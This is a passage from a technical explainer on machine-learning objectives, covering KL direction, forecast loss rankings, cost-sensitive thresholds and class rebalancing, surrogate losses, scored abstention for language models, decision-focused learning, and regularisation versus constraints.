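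Reverse KL has no such simple solution. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) reports that reverse KL has a local minimum near each peak when the peaks are far enough apart. In this example, the best fit is close to one of the peaks, with a mean near −3 or 3 and a variance near 1. The two solutions are equally good by symmetry, so which one training reaches depends on where it starts.

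| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The value of 0.69 in the table is approximately log 2. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves an exact version of this result for targets whose components do not overlap. If the model must equal one of the components, the reverse KL of choosing component i is −log πᵢ, where πᵢ is its share of the target, so the best choice is the largest component. With shares of 90% and 10%, ignoring the smaller component gives a reverse KL of only 0.11. This value does not depend on what the ignored part contains or how many components it has.

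Reverse KL can produce models that are too narrow even when the target has a single peak. For example, the target might be two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the model might treat them as independent. Forward KL then gives each variable its correct variance of 1, while reverse KL gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Reverse KL prefers the smaller variance because a wider model would often produce pairs that are rare in the target.

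The choice between the two directions depends partly on what information about the target is available. Forward KL can be minimised using only samples from the target, which is why ordinary training on data uses it. Reverse KL requires evaluating or estimating the target's density at points the model produces. The choice also depends on the model's purpose. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports suggestions that forward KL may explain the poor quality of some generated images, since it spreads probability between the peaks, and that reverse KL is more useful when good samples matter more than coverage. Both directions also occur in language model training, as discussed in "Imitation and reward objectives in fine-tuning".

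There are intermediate options. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, compares the two directions as measures of loss for approximating a complex distribution by a simpler one. Both belong to the family of alpha-divergences:

D_α(p ‖ q) = ( 1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx ) / ( α(1 − α) )

The alpha-divergence approaches forward KL as α approaches 1 and reverse KL as α approaches 0. At α = ½ it treats the two distributions symmetrically. In the example with two peaks, the wide Gaussian then has a divergence of 0.57 and the Gaussian centred at 3 has 1.16, so the symmetric divergence still favours covering both peaks. The alpha-divergences belong to a larger family, the f-divergences.

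### When consistent losses rank forecasts differently

The same problem arises when someone compares finished models. Patton proves that every loss that is consistent for the mean will give the same ranking of two models that predict the mean if both are correctly specified for the information they use, neither contains estimation error, and one has all the information that the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the loss. He proves corresponding results for quantiles and for forecasts of whole distributions.

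Each of his examples breaks one condition. In the example of non-nested information, one forecaster knows in advance about a small, frequent shift in the outcome, and the other about a large fall that occurs 5% of the time. Losses that give more weight to errors at low values rank the second forecaster higher, while those with enough weight on high values rank the first higher. In the example of estimation error, the true process depends on its last five values. A five-lag model estimated from 36 observations does better than a two-lag model under squared error, but worse under Bregman losses further from squared error. The smaller model leaves out useful information, but it has fewer parameters to estimate.

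Patton also compared forecasts of US inflation between 1982 and 2016. Under squared error, Federal Reserve staff did better than a survey of professional forecasters, which did better than a survey of consumers. Both orderings reversed under some other losses for the mean. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the data illustrate the problem but don't show which group forecasts best. In one comparison between two individual forecasters, the ranking was the same under every loss he tried.

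Losses can agree on which forecast is better even when neither forecaster has all of the other's information. Krüger and Ziegel give the example of an outcome that is the sum of four independent shocks with the same distribution and a mean of zero. One forecaster knows the first two shocks and the other knows the third. The first forecaster has the lower expected loss under every loss that is consistent for the mean. This is because each forecaster's predictions equal the average outcome in the cases where they are made, and the first forecaster's predictions capture more of the variation in the outcome.

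Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, extends this work to forecasts of shares that add up to 1, such as market shares. Suppose the mean shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. One forecast is 40%, 40% and 20%, and the other is 49%, 49% and 2%. Squared error and KL loss both target the mean, but they rank these forecasts in opposite orders:

| Forecast | Excess squared error | Excess KL loss |
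|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.0150 | 0.0367 |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.0096 | 0.0843 |

The second forecast has the lower squared error because it is closer on the two large shares, but KL loss penalises it heavily for putting 2% on a category with a mean share of 10%. The losses disagree about a single forecast of several numbers, so the disagreement doesn't depend on trading accuracy on one input for accuracy on another.

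Navas also identifies a case in which consistent losses must rank models the same way. The Fréchet mean is an average based on a curved measure of distance between sets of shares. With three or more categories, and under the paper's regularity conditions, it has essentially only one consistent loss, so the choice of consistent loss doesn't affect the ranking. This helps only someone who wants the Fréchet mean, which generally differs from the ordinary mean.

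Patton recommends telling forecasters the exact loss in advance so that they can fit their models to it. Telling them only to predict the mean is not enough. He adds that when data are limited, training on another loss may work better than training on the evaluation loss, because the estimates may be less noisy. The section "How the objective sets the cost of different errors" covers the related case of training directly on the cost of decisions.

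### Does the effect fade as models grow?

In the curve example, one extra parameter removed the disagreement. Larger networks can express more functions, so the choice among consistent losses might matter less for them. Patton's results support this when the model class contains the true conditional mean and there is enough data.

In experiments, the effect of weighting the loss also fades, but for a different reason. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights strongly affected how often a network classified images as dogs early in training, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They also took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings. On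 average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test image, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting values agreed 78% of the time.

These networks could fit all their training images, so weighting could not reduce errors on some images by accepting more on others. They still mislabelled 15% to 20% of new images, so they had not found the ideal prediction. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the loss of this effect to the shape of the usual classification losses and show that other losses can restore it. The reasons are in the section "How the loss function chooses among models that fit the data equally well".

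Language models often cannot fit everything in their training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on a mixture of web text and biographies of invented people. When the mixture included 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts in them if they made up 25% of the mixture or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

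Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity reduces its average loss most by storing whatever gives the largest reduction per unit of capacity, so it stores rare facts last. Larger models learned the biographies when they made up a smaller share of the training data, but models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters still had a threshold. The experiment shows that the objective can still determine which errors remain in models of this size. It varied the weights in the average and used log loss throughout, so it does not show how much a different loss would change what a model leaves out.

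Limits on data and computing time have similar effects. A larger model has more parameters to estimate, and Patton's example of estimation error shows that even a correctly specified model can perform worse than a simpler one under some loss functions. If training stops before a network has fitted its data, it can still reduce some errors by increasing others, as happened early in Byrd and Lipton's runs.

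A larger model also cannot recover information that its inputs do not contain. If the inputs to a model of y = x² do not include x, its best prediction is the mean of y, 1/3, under squared error and the median, 1/4, under absolute error, however many parameters it has. Every loss that is consistent for the mean would still give 1/3, because that is the mean of y given no information about x.

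## How the objective sets the cost of different errors

Models of any size make some errors, and these are rarely all equally harmful. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than recalling a healthy person for a second test, but zero-one loss counts both as one mistake. To account for the difference, designers can train a model to predict probabilities and consider the harms only when someone acts on a prediction, or they can make the training objective penalize more harmful errors more heavily.

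### From costs to a threshold

A *cost matrix* gives the cost of each decision under each true outcome. For a screening programme in which a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it could look like this:

| Decision | Person is healthy | Person is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for tests | 1 (false alarm) | 0 |
| Send home | 0 | 10 (miss) |

Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive, here a false alarm, and c_FN for the cost of a false negative, here a miss. If a person is ill with probability p, recalling them has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, and sending them home has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Recall is cheaper when (1 − p) · c_FP < p · c_FN, which rearranges to

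p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold in this example is 1/11, or about 9%. For a person with a 20% risk, recall costs 0.8 on average and sending them home costs 2. At a 5% risk, recall costs 0.95 and sending them home costs 0.5. The programme should therefore recall many people who are probably healthy. If both errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50%.

Correct decisions can have costs too, since an ill person who is recalled still needs the tests. Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding the same amount to both entries in a column of the matrix does not change any decision. Decisions therefore depend only on how much more an error costs than the correct decision for the same outcome.

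These entries are easy to get wrong. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) criticises a matrix published with a set of German credit data. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should cost the same. The mistake distorts the bank's total costs, but by Ling and Sheng's rule it does not affect the decisions. Subtracting 1 from the column for good customers gives every refusal a cost of 0 and every repaid loan a profit of 1. The decisions would go wrong if the bank counted the lost profit twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending. It would then lend at default risks of up to 2/7 instead of 1/6.

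Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The bank can use the same model of the probability of fraud for both payments and change only the threshold.

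The same reasoning explains why someone might choose a lopsided pinball loss for a numerical forecast. Suppose a newsagent loses 90 cents for every paper a customer wanted but could not buy, and 10 cents for every unsold copy. Pinball loss with α = 0.9 equals the newsagent's cost in dollars. Ordering one more copy pays off as long as the chance of selling it is above 10%, so the best order is the 0.9 quantile of demand.

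### Weighting the loss instead of moving the threshold

The alternative is to bring in the costs during training. Suppose log loss counts every ill person ten times. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the expected loss is

−10p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q/(1 − q) = 10 · p/(1 − p), so the best report has ten times the true odds. It exceeds 0.5 when 10p > 1 − p, which again means p > 1/11. If the model is flexible enough to give the best report for every input, cutting the weighted model at 0.5 leads to the same decisions as cutting the ordinary model at 1/11. The reported probabilities are very different, though:

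| True risk | Best report, ordinary log loss | Best report, ill people weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% |

A doctor who read the third column as risks would be badly misled. If the model has learned the best report, dividing the reported odds by ten recovers the true risk. Elkan gives a general version of this correction for classifiers whose training set has a different share of positives from the population. The correction assumes that the two differ in no other way, so that ill people in the training set resemble ill people in the population.

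Medical researchers often *rebalance* their training data when a disease is rare, by duplicating positive cases or discarding negative ones until the two classes are equal. On average, this has the same effect as a class weight. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested the practice on records of 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20% of which were malignant. With a threshold of 0.5, an ordinary logistic regression detected only 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. Rebalancing raised detection to around 70–75% and lowered the share of benign tumours cleared to around 74–78%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.19 had a similar effect.

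The rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. This is close to the 4.2 that the formula predicts from the ratio of benign to malignant tumours in the training set. On the study's measure of clinical value, if doctors had used these models to select patients for treatment at a stated risk of 30% or more, the harm from unnecessary treatment would have outweighed the benefit.

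The result holds up well on other data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk, but it worsened the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. They tested only rebalancing to equal class sizes, so a milder correction might worsen it less.

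Researchers disagree about how easy it is to repair the probabilities afterwards. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that for ensembles of decision trees, one recalibration step on held-out data roughly restored them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method that creates artificial positive cases, cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work. A simple correction can undo a uniform shift in the odds, but it cannot recover discarded cases or remove patterns from unrealistic artificial ones. If a user needs probabilities, it is safer to train on the original data and move the threshold, as Elkan recommended.

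The case for weighting is stronger when the model is misspecified. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prove that with enough data, moving the threshold is optimal for every cost ratio if the model class contains the true probabilities. Otherwise, the best model can depend on the costs. In their example, two overlapping Gaussian classes have a curved ideal boundary, but the classifier can only draw a straight line. As the cost ratio goes from one extreme to the other, the best line rotates by 90 degrees, whereas moving the threshold of an ordinary model shifts its line without rotating it.

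They also tested both methods on 1,000 past loan applications to a German bank, weighting each applicant by the money at stake. The average profit per applicant was 3.0 Deutsche Marks with a moved threshold and 19.8 with a weighted loss. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, but a test comparing the methods applicant by applicant favoured weighting. On two small datasets with artificial costs, weighting made little difference.

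Weighting also has practical drawbacks. The model has to be retrained whenever the costs change, and a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the loss, which encourages overfitting. Class weights can lose their effect in networks that fit their training data perfectly, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiment.

### Surrogate losses

If only the decisions matter, the obvious objective is the number of errors, weighted by severity if necessary. Gradient descent cannot minimise it, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is also computationally intractable for many model classes. Training therefore uses a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to minimise.

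Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model output a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. The product s = y · f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the score is further on the right side of zero. Common surrogates are functions of s:

- Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s). Support vector machines use it.
- Logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), which is log loss for a model that reports the probability 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) for the positive class.
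- Exponential loss is e^(−s). AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, uses it.
- Focal loss multiplies logistic loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability given to the correct class and γ is a positive setting, often 2.

| Loss | Wrong, s = −2 | Barely right, s = 0.5 | Clearly right, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
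| Exponential | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.050 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 1.65 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

A surrogate must at least lead to the right decision when the model is flexible enough. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, for every input where one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best score. For example, if an input is positive with probability 0.8, its expected exponential loss is 0.8e^(−f) + 0.2e^f, which has a minimum of 0.8 at f = 0.69. If f is zero or negative, the lowest expected loss is 1, at f = 0, so the condition holds for this input. It holds for every such input when the loss is a convex function of s that slopes downwards at s = 0, which includes hinge, logistic and exponential loss.

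For a classification-calibrated loss, a model whose expected surrogate loss is close to the lowest possible also has an error rate close to the lowest possible. Bartlett and colleagues derive the best general bound for each loss. If the expected hinge loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the error rate is within 2 percentage points of its minimum. The same gap in exponential loss guarantees only that the error rate is within about 20 points. These minima are over all functions. A misspecified model may be unable to get close to the lowest surrogate loss, in which case the bound gives little assurance.

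The surrogates also differ in what the scores mean. Under logistic loss, the best score is the log-odds of the positive class, so a user can move the threshold to suit any costs. Under hinge loss, the best score is +1 if the probability of the positive class is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. In the screening example, people with risks of 5% and 30% would both get −1, so no threshold could separate them. A hinge-loss classifier therefore needs the cost weights during training. But it does not have to model the probabilities, and points with s above 1 have no further influence on the fit.

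Focal loss, developed for finding objects in images, reduces the influence of easy examples without removing it. With γ = 2, an example keeps 1% of its log loss if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 81% if the model gives it 0.1. This helps keep the many easy background regions from dominating the total loss. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is classification-calibrated but not strictly proper, so minimizing its expected value leads to optimal classification decisions but generally not to the true class probabilities.

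The errors in these probabilities can be large. With two classes and γ = 2, the report that minimises the loss is only 0.70 for an event with a true probability of 0.91, and a true risk of 0.2% becomes a report of 9%. A screening programme that applied the 1/11 threshold to these reports would therefore recall everyone with a true risk above 0.2%. The paper gives a formula for converting the reports back into true probabilities. By that formula, the correct threshold for this programme is a report of about 0.30.

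### The option to abstain

A model that answers questions can also decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is pa − (1 − p)b, which is positive when p > b/(a + b). This is the threshold from the cost matrix again. To make the threshold equal a chosen value τ, set a = 1 − τ and b = τ:

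| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 − τ |
| Wrong answer | −τ |
| "I don't know" | 0 |

The expected score of an answer is then p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ, so answering is better than abstaining when p > τ. With τ = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct one gains. With τ = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Many benchmarks are scored this way (see "Training objective, evaluation metric and intended purpose").

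Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used this rule to train and test Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on short factual questions. They compared two methods. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to earn a higher score by either answering or abstaining. In the second, the model always proposed an answer, and a separately trained *selector* estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The system gave the answer only if this probability was above τ. They trained the selector with log loss, so the second method follows the earlier approach of predicting probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards.

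The main test used 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA collection and two values of τ, 0.65 and 0.85, that the reinforcement learning had not used. A second test used 500 questions from NQ-Open.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, τ fixed at 0.75 in the reward | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
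| Reinforcement learning, reward matched to the stated τ | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Filter using the original model's confidence | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | none given | 0 |

The middle two columns are for TriviaQA. The selector answered more questions than the confidence filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. It scored higher than the filter in all three training runs. At τ = 0.85, the filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered about 21%. Exact matching against a list of accepted answers sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, but the selector kept its advantage after a partial human review.

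On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector had learned and calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA, and they did not transfer well enough to NQ-Open. The scoring rule makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of a correct answer is above τ, but it does not ensure that a model estimates that probability accurately.

The results for reinforcement learning were less clear. Matching the reward to the stated threshold seemed to help, but in some runs the difference went the other way. Terven and colleagues point out one possible obstacle. Their method compares the reward for each response with the average reward of other responses to the same question. If all of these responses are answers, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison does not change and the penalty for an error has no direct effect on the update.

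Penalizing errors at all made a much larger difference. In an earlier experiment, Terven and colleagues trained some models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the scoring rule with penalties, Qwen3-14B scored 0.17 lower on TriviaQA and 0.31 lower on NQ-Open after this training than after training with the penalties. Two smaller models also did worse. This is good evidence that the reward affects how a model trades wrong answers against abstentions. The main experiment does not settle whether reinforcement learning or a selector is better in general, since the two used different training procedures and amounts of data.

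### Training on the cost of decisions

Some predictions are used to make decisions more complicated than yes or no, such as choosing a delivery route or an investment portfolio. The usual approach is to train a model to predict travel times or returns, then give the predictions to a program that finds the best decision. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains the predictor on the cost of the resulting decisions. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) defines the loss, called *regret*, as the true cost of the decision made from the prediction minus the true cost of the best possible decision.

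The curve from the previous section gives a small example. A main road takes 60x² minutes, where x measures traffic and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A side road always takes 15 minutes, so the main road is faster when x is below 0.5. The model can only predict a time of the form wx. Minimizing squared error gives w = 45, which puts the forecast for the main road below 15 minutes only when x is below 1/3. Drivers who follow the forecast therefore take the slower side road when x is between 1/3 and 0.5. With w = 30, the forecast crosses 15 minutes at exactly x = 0.5, so every decision is right even though the squared error is higher.

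| Forecast for the main road | Average squared error | Average regret, side road takes 15 min | Average regret, side road takes 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45x | 45 | 0.74 min | 0.26 min |
| 30x | 120 | 0 min | 1.77 min |

The last column shows the risk. If the side road slows to 40 minutes, the model with w = 30 always recommends the main road, even when the main road takes an hour. The model trained with squared error now does better. As before, adding an x² term to the model would remove the conflict. More generally, when the quantity to be minimized is a weighted sum of unknowns, as travel time is for a route, the best decision depends only on the means of those unknowns, so a sufficiently flexible model trained with squared error leads to the right decisions.

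Liu explains that decision-focused learning can do better when the model is misspecified but may learn more slowly from data when the model is well specified. Regret discards much of the information in each observation. In the example, every curve that crosses 15 minutes at x = 0.5 has zero regret, whatever its shape elsewhere. With squared error, a journey in heavy traffic helps to fit the whole curve, but it has no effect on regret as long as the forecast stays above 15 minutes. Ignoring this information wastes data if the model class contains the true curve.

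Regret is also hard to minimise, for the same reason as zero-one error, because small changes in a forecast usually leave the chosen route, and therefore the regret, the same. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found that in a budget allocation problem, the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as that of the decision loss, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. The paper's method starts by giving the two directions equal weight, and one version gradually shifts towards the decision loss. Other methods use surrogates, such as SPO+, a convex loss that is never smaller than the regret.

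Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, measured the gains on a task of finding the cheapest path through a 5 × 5 grid. The costs of the 40 links were polynomial functions of the inputs, while the model was linear, so a higher degree meant more severe misspecification. They compared squared error with several decision-focused methods, including SPO+ and their own method, PEAR, which removes the parts of the prediction error that do not affect the decision. The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost:

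| Degree of the true cost function | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

The methods were almost equal at degree 2, and the advantage of the decision-focused ones grew with the degree. Another decision-focused method, which estimates gradients by perturbing the solver's inputs, had a regret of 14.8% at degree 8, almost no better than squared error. Random noise in the costs also narrowed the gap. At the highest noise level, regret at degree 8 was 20.7% with squared error and 10.4% with PEAR. In a test on real share prices from 2010 to 2024, regret was 90.8% with squared error and 85.4% with PEAR, but PEAR's result varied by about seven points between runs.

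Lee and colleagues then changed the decision problem after training, much like the slower side road in the example. Squared error held up best when they swapped the start and end of the path, and when they allowed the share portfolio to bet on falling prices, which the training problem had ruled out. On a third task, choosing items to fit a limited capacity, a tighter limit hurt squared error more than it hurt the decision-focused methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that this task depends mainly on ranking the items by value, which models learn well from decision-focused training.

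## Constraints, penalties and regularisers

Besides prediction error, a training objective can contain a regulariser, a penalty or a constraint. A *regulariser* favours some models over others, such as those with small parameters. Designers prefer small parameters only because they expect models that have them to predict better on new data. A *penalty* is a term that grows with a quantity somebody wants less of, such as the memory a model uses. The model may use more memory if this reduces prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. A *constraint* sets a limit that the model must meet, however much accuracy it loses. For example, a model that needs 3 GB of memory is useless on a phone with only 2 GB free.

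Regularisers and penalties both enter the objective J(θ) as the term λ · P(θ). A constraint instead removes from the ranking every parameterisation that breaks the limit. Designers often replace a constraint with a penalty and look for a value of λ that makes the model meet the limit. Whether such a value exists depends on the shape of the problem.

### Weight decay and the L1 penalty

The most common regulariser adds the squares of the weights (the parameters that multiply inputs) to the average loss L:

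L(w) + (λ/2) · Σ wⱼ²

The slope of the added term in any one weight w is λw, so a step of gradient descent with step size η becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · ∂L/∂w

Each step shrinks the weight by a fixed proportion before adjusting it to fit the data, which is why the method is called *weight decay*.

*Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of two thermometers side by side. One model gives their readings weights of 1 and 1, and another gives them weights of 501 and −499. The readings are almost equal, so the two models make similar predictions, but the second magnifies any difference between the thermometers. On a small training set, magnifying these differences may reduce the error slightly by chance, and the second model then fails on new readings. The sums of squared weights are 2 and 500,002, so even a very small λ gives the first model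 a lower penalised loss.

The chapter also describes a linear model with 200 weights, trained on 300 noisy examples once in each of four software frameworks. On new data, a model that ignored the inputs would have a loss of 1.5, and a model with the true weights would have a loss of 0.5. Without weight decay the final loss was between 1.08 and 1.80, and with λ = 1/3 it was between 0.75 and 1.04. Stopping the runs without weight decay after two or three passes through the data gave 0.81 to 1.03, which is nearly as good. A preference for small weights can therefore arise without any regulariser, as "How the loss function chooses among models that fit the data equally well" explains.

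The L1 penalty, λ · Σ |wⱼ|, uses absolute values instead of squares, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. A calculation with one weight shows why. Suppose the data alone would give the weight a value of y, and the loss is ½(y − w)². With weight decay, the slope of the objective is w − y + λw, which is zero at

w = y / (1 + λ)

This shrinks the weight but never makes it zero unless y is zero. With the L1 penalty, the slope for positive w is w − y + λ, which is zero at w = y − λ, and this solution is positive only if y is above λ. Similarly, the solution is w = y + λ if y is below −λ. If y lies between −λ and λ, the objective rises in both directions from zero, so the best weight is exactly zero. *Sparse Modeling in Quantum Many-Body Problems* (2019) calls this mapping from y to the best weight the soft threshold function.

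| Weight from the data alone | Weight decay, λ = 1 | L1 penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |

Weight decay adds almost no penalty for a small step away from zero, because its slope, λw, is zero there. L1 adds a penalty of λ per unit from the start, so a weight leaves zero only if doing so improves the fit by more than λ per unit.

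Both regularisers depend on the units of the inputs. If a designer converts a length from metres to millimetres, the weight on that input becomes 1,000 times smaller and its squared term a million times smaller, although the model makes the same predictions. Designers therefore usually rescale all inputs to a similar range first.

### Regularisers as prior beliefs

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, multiplied by the prior probability of the weights. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of a loss and a regulariser. If the noise is normal with variance σ² and the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the most probable weights minimise

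(1/2σ²) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + (1/2τ²) · Σ wⱼ²

Multiplying by σ²/n gives the weight decay objective with λ = σ²/(nτ²). λ is therefore larger when the data are noisier or the belief in small weights is stronger, and smaller when there are more data. The experiment's value of 1/3 came from this formula, with σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and n = 300. Outside such artificial problems, nobody knows σ and τ, so designers choose λ by testing several values on held-out data.

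A Laplace prior, with a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), leads to the L1 penalty in the same way. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) shows that using L1 does not imply a belief that the weights follow a Laplace distribution. A Laplace distribution gives zero probability to a weight of exactly zero, and long lists of draws from it are not even approximately sparse. By the paper's formula, the largest 10% of the draws in magnitude account for about 60% of the sum of squares, so setting the rest to zero would lose the other 40%. The paper also proves that, when such a list must be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries, plain least squares can do better than a method that is told in advance which entries are the largest.

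The algebra is correct, but it applies only to the single most probable set of weights, and the exact zeros come from choosing that set. An objective can be useful even when the matching probability model is false, as squared error can be when the noise isn't normal. Someone may use L1 because a model with few non-zero weights takes less computation to run or is easier to read.

### A price or a limit

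A designer could also limit the size of the weights instead of charging for it. If the loss and the penalty are both convex (never curving downwards), this makes little difference in principle. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, explain that under weak further assumptions, every solution of the limited problem also solves the penalised problem for some λ, and the reverse. The one-weight example shows how the two correspond:

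| Weight from the data alone | L1 penalty, λ = 1 | Limit \|w\| ≤ 2 | λ that would match the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The penalty has a fixed coefficient and lets the weight vary with the data, whereas the limit caps the weight and lets the equivalent penalty coefficient vary. That coefficient, shown in the last column, is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint.

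Bach and colleagues find a regulariser easier to tune as a penalty than as a constraint, because performance usually changes little with small changes in the penalty weight λ but is sensitive to small changes in the limit. With a memory budget, however, the designer knows the limit but not which λ would keep the model within it.

### When no price gives the right answer

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025, since revised) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty, the common practice of adding the restricted quantity to the loss with a fixed coefficient, is often the wrong way to handle a non-negotiable requirement. In their view, there may be no coefficient that leads to the right solution, and if there is one, finding it can take many training runs. They add that the limit no longer appears in the objective, so someone can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which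 looks like routine tuning.

They accept penalties for soft preferences, where a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem needs. The third reason also seems weaker than the others, because a team can write the limit into its release criteria and test the finished model against it, regardless of how the model was trained.

Their example of the first problem is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x that satisfies the constraint, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.524 and cos x is about 0.866.

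The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x for a coefficient c ≥ 0. Its second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is negative on the interval, so the curve bends downwards and its lowest point is at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

| Objective | Solution x | cos x | sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint sin x ≤ 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| Penalty with c below 1 | 1.571 | 0 | 1 |
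| Penalty with c above 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With c = 1, both ends are equally good. No coefficient gives x = 0.524; the penalised solution always either breaks the limit or stays further below it than necessary. Using the Lagrange multiplier as the coefficient does not help, since for ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.577, and with that coefficient the right answer, x = 0.524, is the *highest* point of the penalised curve.

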